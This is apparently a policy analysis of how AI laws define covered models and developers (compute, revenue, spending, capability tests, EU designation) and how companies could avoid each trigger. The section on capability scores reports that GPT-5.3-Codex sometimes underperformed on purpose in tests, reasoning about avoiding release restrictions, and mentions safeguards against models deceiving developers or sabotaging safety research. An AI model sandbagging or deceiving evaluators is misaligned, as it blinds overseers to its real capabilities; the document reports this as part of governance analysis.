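Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below 10^25. They think a newly trained model under that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. If so, a company could avoid the waiting period by doing its research with small new models.

How soon this would work depends on how fast training methods improve. A new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match an older one trained with 10^26 only after a tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes almost seven months even at the fastest estimated rate. The claim therefore holds for a wait of three or four months only if the older model used not much more than 10^25 operations.

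A company might be able to get a good enough small model straight away through distillation, by training a student model on the outputs of its newest large model. It is unclear whether SB 27 would allow this during the wait, because a student below the 10^25 threshold is not a frontier model and training it might not count as frontier research. Removing or revising the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would resolve this uncertainty.

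The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, since it counts only spending on models above 10^25. A company with a $3 billion research budget could spend $900 million on those models and the rest on smaller ones, and neither limit would apply. Limiting its spending this way would hurt a company that needs very large training runs to compete, but much less if it could do most of its research with small models.

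Whether a company meets the cap also depends on how it counts. The bill measures computing power in operations but lets each developer choose its method, so a company can pick the method and the assignment of chips that make its research share look smallest. Suppose half of a company's computing capacity, measured by the chips' top speed, does research and half serves customers. The research share is then 50 percent by that measure. But if the research chips run at 40 percent of their top speed and the others at 20 percent, research accounts for two-thirds of the operations actually performed. Under a 50 percent cap, the company would comply by the first method and be well over the limit by the second.

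The regulator would have no power to audit the published figures until independent checks begin on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage (also left blank) of worldwide revenue, per violation per day, but any fine would require evidence that the share was wrong.

A very large developer could also let others do the research. Start-ups could use its newest model for AI research without any wait, and their work would not count towards its cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would get back to the developer. This resembles splitting a model's training among several companies, with each staying under a limit that their combined work exceeds.

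The bill has a way to correct some of this. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress by other means or require a minimum amount of compute for safety work. Focal News reports that the office would also adjust the caps quarterly. No other procedure for updating a limit in California or the EU is nearly that fast. Even so, Lifland and colleagues think a gain of about a year would be quite optimistic.

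### Anthropic's proposal to Congress

Congress is considering drafts with different thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, uses California's threshold of 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Anthropic wants 10^25. If Congress enacted 10^26, California's Department of Technology would have to consider recommending the same figure, even if AB 1 had lowered the state's threshold.

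In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

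A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so the 2026 version would leave out more mid-sized companies.

Under the framework, a developer would have to produce a system card when a covered model is materially more capable, in any of four areas of risk, than every covered model it has already deployed, or when it has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. This would apply whatever the model is called. But if the developer's latest deployed model is also its best, the next model is compared with that one, so ten small upgrades in a row might never trigger a card. A separate report every six months would catch most of this gradual change, because it has to discuss material changes since the previous report. It would also cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, apparently including a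 distilled student model below 10^25.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it combines the 10^25 threshold with a $500 million revenue test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in bill form (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

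Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill for making a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The people who objected to the threshold itself thought it covered too much.

### Would 10^25 catch start-ups?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is the best-known critic of the lower number. On the day the draft became public, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that 10^25 is about a hundredth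 of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. Smaller developers would then bear costs that large ones can absorb more easily.

He is right that a training run of 10^25 operations is no longer at the frontier. A run of 10^26 costs about $100 million, so one of 10^25 costs around $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. His factor of 100 is less well supported, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. The gap between the proposed threshold and some very capable models is therefore less than tenfold.

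But Anthropic's proposal also has a company-size test. A start-up that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations but earns $40 million and spends $150 million on research would meet only the compute condition. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, 陈 (2026) thinks that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both. 陈 nevertheless agrees with part of Sacks's complaint, arguing that established companies can adapt to such rules most cheaply while newcomers face high entry costs.

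The answer depends a good deal on the proposal. The table applies the tests to three invented companies. It assumes that AB 1 keeps SB 53's distinction between large developers and others, and that the second company spends its entire research budget on models above 10^25.

| Company | SB 53 now | SB 53 with AB 1's threshold | Anthropic's framework | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model of 1.5 × 10^25; $40 million revenue; $150 million research | Not covered | Covered, lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
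| Well-funded laboratory: model of 8 × 10^25; $50 million revenue; $2 billion research | Not covered | Covered, lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
| Large company: largest model 9 × 10^24; $5 billion AI revenue; $3 billion research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against AB 1 than against the Anthropic proposal he was criticising. SB 53's lighter duties apply regardless of a company's revenue, but a company that can pay for a $10 million training run can probably meet them. Legislators who wanted to spare start-ups entirely could add a size test for these duties too.

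The word "eventually" is the hardest part of his claim to answer. AI revenue is growing fast, and a company may pass $500 million within a few years of its founding. An agency that reviewed the criteria every year might also recommend lower limits. Anthropic would presumably reply that a company of that size is no longer a start-up in the sense that matters, and that agency powers should come with safeguards against overreach, as its framework says.

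Sacks doesn't mention that size tests also exempt a small company that fine-tunes someone else's large model or buys a large model's outputs to train a student model. Stronger protections for start-ups therefore make them more useful to anyone who wants to do work the law regulates without being covered by it.

### A definition that moves by itself

The Center for Data Innovation objects to any fixed compute threshold. It sees no strong technical basis for the existing ones and points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when President Biden's order introduced that number in 2023. The Center says xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. A threshold chosen that way will eventually cover far too many models, while distillation and similar methods let equally capable models stay below it.

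The Center wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition. That body would work with the private sector, base the definition on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. States would then have less reason to adopt diverging definitions.

This would deal with distillation better than any compute figure, because a student model that could plan a serious cyberattack would be covered however its developer had trained it. But a company would find it harder to know before training whether the law applied. A moving definition could also stop covering models that are still dangerous. If "frontier" means the few most advanced models, last year's most dangerous model drops out when better ones appear. The Center's emphasis on risky capabilities would avoid this only if the agency fixed the level of danger and let the number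 of covered models grow, but the Center wants to keep that number small.

### What a lower line does to splitting and distillation

The EU already has a threshold of 10^25, but unrelated companies can still split training so that none of them has the systemic-risk duties. Lowering California's threshold would leave a similar gap at a smaller scale.

The next table estimates the best performance a developer could get from a model without crossing each threshold under SB 53's counting rules. It expresses that performance as the compute a conventionally trained model would need to match it. The figures for compute savings come from Pistillo and Villalobos, who mostly drew them from much smaller models, so they are only a rough guide.

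| Method | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains in stages | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Two unrelated companies each do half the training | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Enlarging an existing model, with a saving of half | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Distillation, with a saving of 2.5 to 10 times | 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Ten attempts at each mathematics problem | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |

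Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations cuts every compute figure tenfold but leaves every avoidance method working. The change is still useful because a student model trained at the 10^25 threshold, even with the full tenfold saving, would only match a conventional model trained with 10^26 operations, which is about where California originally meant to start regulating.

The lower threshold would also change who gains from avoidance. A leading company that wanted to sell an exempt model would have to keep it under 10^25, which for its best products would usually mean falling behind competitors. It would have more to gain from avoiding the threshold with small, specialised models, such as one trained mainly to find software flaws, and, under SB 27, with small models used for internal research. Smaller companies would have more reason to plan around the threshold than they do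 now, because they can afford a $10 million training run but mostly can't afford a $100 million one.

A tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel the improvement. Researchers' estimates imply that such a gain takes between seven months and a little over two years. If AB 1 passed as an ordinary statute and took effect in January 2028, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen to less than a third of what it was when the bill was introduced, even at the slowest estimated rate.

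Changing which compute counts toward a threshold could affect which models are covered as much as changing the number would. If AB 1 copied the EU's number but not its rule on counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, a student model trained partly on a larger model's private text could be above the threshold in the EU but below it in California.

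## Triggers based on company size, capability or official designation

Lawmakers can decide who must follow an AI law without counting operations, by looking at a company's revenue or spending, what its models can do, or whether a regulator has designated a particular model. California and the EU already use some of these triggers alongside compute. Each trigger blocks some ways of avoiding a compute threshold and makes others more attractive.

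### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control one another or have the same controlling owner, so a corporate group can't avoid the threshold by training models in one subsidiary and selling them through another. Changing a model's release name or version number doesn't affect the revenue total either.

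The revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a rich company whose models all took fewer than 10^26 operations. It also misses laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. A laboratory that sold nothing in 2026 and earned $2 billion in 2027 would remain a smaller developer until January 2028, however powerful its models were. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. A technology company with $100 billion in sales could therefore hold a minority stake, supply the chips and get early access to the models without making the laboratory a large developer.

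A spending test would cover a laboratory like that. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would apply to a developer that spends at least $100 million on compute for foundation models within 12 months and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of California's threshold. A company that trained a $200 million teacher model and a $20 million student in the same year would meet both conditions, and dividing the training into stages would not change its total spending.

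Spending depends on prices, however, so two companies can report different sums for the same training run. One might rent its chips at the market rate, while the other owns them and counts only electricity and depreciation. Unless the law sets a standard price for compute, the company that owns its chips can appear much smaller than the one that rents them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

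Some researchers would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording for a law that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (California's SB 27 would use the same sum.) They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become riskier after the manufacturer ships them, so regulators can approve them one by one.

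Under such a law, nobody would need to decide whether 5.1 is a new model. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or selling. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called it a new release, an update or a product change. The law would cover a small student model because it covered the model's developer. The company would still have to judge what counts as a large gain, but a mistake would only delay disclosure until the next regular report.

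Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute is becoming too hard to define. It is unclear whether repeated work should count twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or whether all the compute for running a model becomes training compute if the model keeps learning from its users after release. A company might also use a model above the threshold to invent a better design, then use that design to train a model below it. States could treat these cases differently, so that the same model was covered in one state and exempt in another. Some capable models already fell below a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that year, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer operations than that to train.

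A law that covers the company can deal with some risks that have little to do with any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or run hundreds of small models together as a system more dangerous than any of them alone.

The obvious way around a company-based law is to divide the spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal status if its owners abuse it, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. A sham split would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

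That works well for subsidiaries but less well for independent companies. Three unconnected firms could each spend $900 million, one on base models, one on synthetic data and one on reinforcement learning, and trade the results. The sample wording would cover none of them, although together they would have spent $2.7 billion. If one firm paid another to do research, the payment would probably count as the paying firm's own spending. But if it bought a licence for a finished model, it could argue that it had bought a product rather than research.

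Cheap imitation is a harder problem for triggers based on company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. At the slowest published rate of efficiency gains, threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years. A company could spend that much without coming near any of the size tests.

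In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo prefer thresholds that combine compute with other measures over thresholds based on the developer, at least for now. They argue that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, while the companies that build them vary widely. They think compute is the best measure for a threshold because it is clear, measurable, related to the risk and difficult to circumvent. They would use it as a first filter, followed by capability tests, which track risk more closely and should stay useful for longer. They also suggest exemptions that a developer could earn later, for instance if a model had been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question.

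The two positions are closer than they look. Arnold and Bernardo want triggers to consider more than compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as an intermediate step, a law that uses a model's compute to identify the company and then regulates the company's activities as a whole. SB 53 partly follows this approach. A developer becomes subject to the law by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the requirements for transparency and incident reports still depend on the particular model.

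### How a company decides that a version needs testing

A capability threshold is a level of tested or judged ability at which extra duties begin. California requires large developers to define their own thresholds in their safety frameworks rather than setting one itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an Assembly committee added this idea to SB 53 on the advice of the state's expert working group. Each company also decides when a changed model needs testing against those thresholds.

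The most precise rule was the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.1. A model counted as "notably more capable", and needed another full assessment, if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold since the last one. Suppose a company trains a model with twice as much compute as before, using methods that are 2.2 times as efficient. Effective compute has risen 4.4-fold, so the model needs the full assessment. This rule accounts for efficiency gains much better than a legal compute threshold does. But the company has to estimate the gain itself, and if it chose 1.9 instead of 2.2, the increase would be 3.8-fold and the model would not need the assessment.

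Other companies define their triggers in words instead of numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated report. The framework does not quantify "materially". It says OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, informed by evaluations, human testing and outside experts.

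Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes how Google applied this in February 2026. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

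Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, which would mean that the public used an undocumented frontier model for seven days under an old name. Google's statements don't confirm this. But a capability trigger shouldn't depend on which model was running, because performance had materially increased even if the score rose that much through extra reasoning alone. The best argument for Google is that ARC-AGI-2 measures puzzle-solving, so a higher score need not mean that the model is better at building weapons or breaking into computers.

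In all these cases the company makes the judgment and has a strong interest in the result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards.

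A company can also choose which document binds it. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and left its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner than the scaling policy, because it has risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, writes that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

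### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, one of these company-written thresholds became the subject of a complaint under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, so it applied its safeguards against misuse.

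The Midas Project alleged that, under the framework, a High rating also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so failing to follow it would also break the law.

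OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for any internal use of a High model. It had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

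Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found them unambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same view. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI interpreted it in its own favour in the document that accompanied the release, and a company that can do that can move a threshold after a model has crossed it.

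OpenAI's reading also depends on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to measure. In the same system card, it described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards. But OpenAI assumed that it didn't, even though it had assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability when it couldn't rule that out.

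In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem itself. It was already monitoring the model's behaviour in internal use, and found signs that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. It also acknowledged that this monitoring happened after the fact and so could not have prevented harm.

No public ruling or penalty is known to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When the office later subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, it said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

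The state eventually sued under different laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These have no compute, revenue or capability threshold, so a model's small size would be no defence. The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. Such general laws are a useful backstop, but the state used them only after models had attacked another company, whereas SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence about such risks beforehand.

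The same argument about GPT-5.3-Codex might be harder to make today. The framework that OpenAI published in May has a second cybersecurity tier that closely matches the old definition of High, but OpenAI commits only to tailoring its safeguards to the model "as appropriate". OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which still guides its safety work, was written for larger disasters than SB 53. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

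### What a capability score depends on

Even an honest company can get very different answers from capability tests. One reason is the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 10 percent of the time. If the tester lets it try 16 times and counts any success as a pass, its chance of passing is:

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

OpenAI used 16 attempts per scenario in its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks for the model to attack, but measured success on a single attempt in CVE-Bench, a test on flaws in real web applications. The same model can score 10 percent on a single attempt and 81 percent when one success in 16 attempts is enough. Both measures are reasonable, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while one who has to avoid detection needs to succeed consistently.

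Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex tool and compared it with two older models. Irregular ran at least one of the older models in its own harness. The table shows the success rates Irregular measured beside the results from OpenAI's Cyber Range.

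| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | 80% | 53% | 47% |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored far higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, did as well or better in every category. A regulator with only Irregular's figures might have concluded that the new release needed no extra attention. Part of the gap in OpenAI's test comes from how OpenAI counted. The 47 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking appears to count as failures four new scenarios that OpenAI didn't run on that model. On the other 11, it passed 64 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 91 percent.

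Safety training can hide what a model is able to do. On 30 percent of the questions in a biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused to answer or deliberately gave a limited answer. OpenAI counts these responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because someone who removed the safety training might get the full answer. Apollo Research, a testing company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose in capability tests, and in some cases its written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its release.

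OpenAI's 2026 framework treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible, but it means a low score can't prove that a model is below a threshold. A law with a capability trigger would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals, and keep these rules up to date. Otherwise a company close to the threshold could use a weak harness, allow one attempt and report an accurate score that understates what the model can do.

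A company could also avoid a capability trigger by testing less. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, companies will have a reason not to look for one. This would be especially damaging now, while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. A trigger based on spending or compute avoids this problem, because the company's duty to test doesn't depend on what it finds.

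A fixed score limit in a company's own rules can fail in simpler ways. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49 percent of the time, just within the limit, which may be a coincidence.

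Gallagher wants outsiders to write the tests. In the United States, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against. For AI, the government could similarly define the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop the methods. Developers could then no longer reinterpret their own thresholds, though the outside testers would still have to deal with harnesses, refusals and models that underperform.

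### Designation by the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may also designate an individual general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

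An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission has to consider. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. They also cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the Commission also considers the number of other registered users.

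Suppose a student model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as its much larger teacher and has 12,000 business customers in Europe. The compute presumption doesn't apply to it, but the Commission could designate it based on its test results and reach. The Commission would not have to work out how much of the teacher's compute to count, or whether the model performed well because of distillation or a better algorithm. For the same reason, it could designate a model that several unrelated companies had trained in turn, although it would first have to establish which of them was the provider.

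Renaming a model would not remove its designation, because the Commission treats later versions built on the same pre-training run as the same model. A new pre-training run would produce a new model with no designation, and the Commission would have to start again. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP costs only about $9 million, so if the procedure were slow, a company could retrain from scratch every few months and replace each model before it was designated. The company might also try to stay under 10,000 business users by selling through resellers, whose customers would not be registered with the provider. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that count.

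A provider contesting its model's classification has to show that the model is an exception to the presumption if it is above 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission has to justify designating a model below that threshold. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

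There is no public sign that the Commission had designated a model below 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. It may have had little need to, since many leading models are well above that figure. Designation is also slow, because the Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its conclusion, probably after release, while a compute threshold can impose duties before training begins. A developer planning a small model can't be sure whether the Commission will designate it, and compute thresholds were meant to avoid that uncertainty.

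### How the triggers compare

The table assumes that regulators can obtain accurate figures. "Staged training" means that one company does all the stages.

| Trigger | Renaming | Staged training | Distillation | Efficiency gains | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute total (SB 53) | No help | No help | Works for most students | Works | Use methods whose compute doesn't count |
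| Compute plus revenue (SB 53's heavier duties) | No help | No help | Works if the company has no model above 10^26 | Works if the company has no model above 10^26 | Rely on investors' money, or license a base model |
| Company spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | No help | No help | Works only for an unrelated, smaller company | Works only for a company that spends little | Buy results from independent companies |
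| Capability test by the developer | No help if the comparison is with the last fully tested model | Same as renaming | No help if testing is thorough | No help if testing is thorough | Test weakly, or reinterpret the threshold |
| Designation by the Commission | No help | No help | Works until the Commission acts | Works until the Commission acts | Retrain before the decision, or limit the number of users |

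A law's reach depends on how it combines its triggers as well as on which ones it uses. SB 53 joins compute and revenue with "and", so a company can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either figure. Adding a size test this way protects small companies, but it cannot cover a model that the compute test misses. The EU in effect joins compute and designation with "or", so a provider has to stay below the compute threshold and also avoid designation.

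A state could also cover any developer with either a model above 10^25 operations or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. This law would include a company that spends $3 billion a year on research but keeps every model just under 10^25 operations. SB 53, AB 1, SB 27 and Anthropic's proposal would not cover that company. The law would also include a start-up with one model of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but legislators could give companies that meet only the compute condition the lighter set of duties.

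Even that law would not cover a small company that bought a leading model's outputs and used them to train a dangerous model for $9 million. Only a capability test or an official designation could cover the company, and someone would first have to examine its model.
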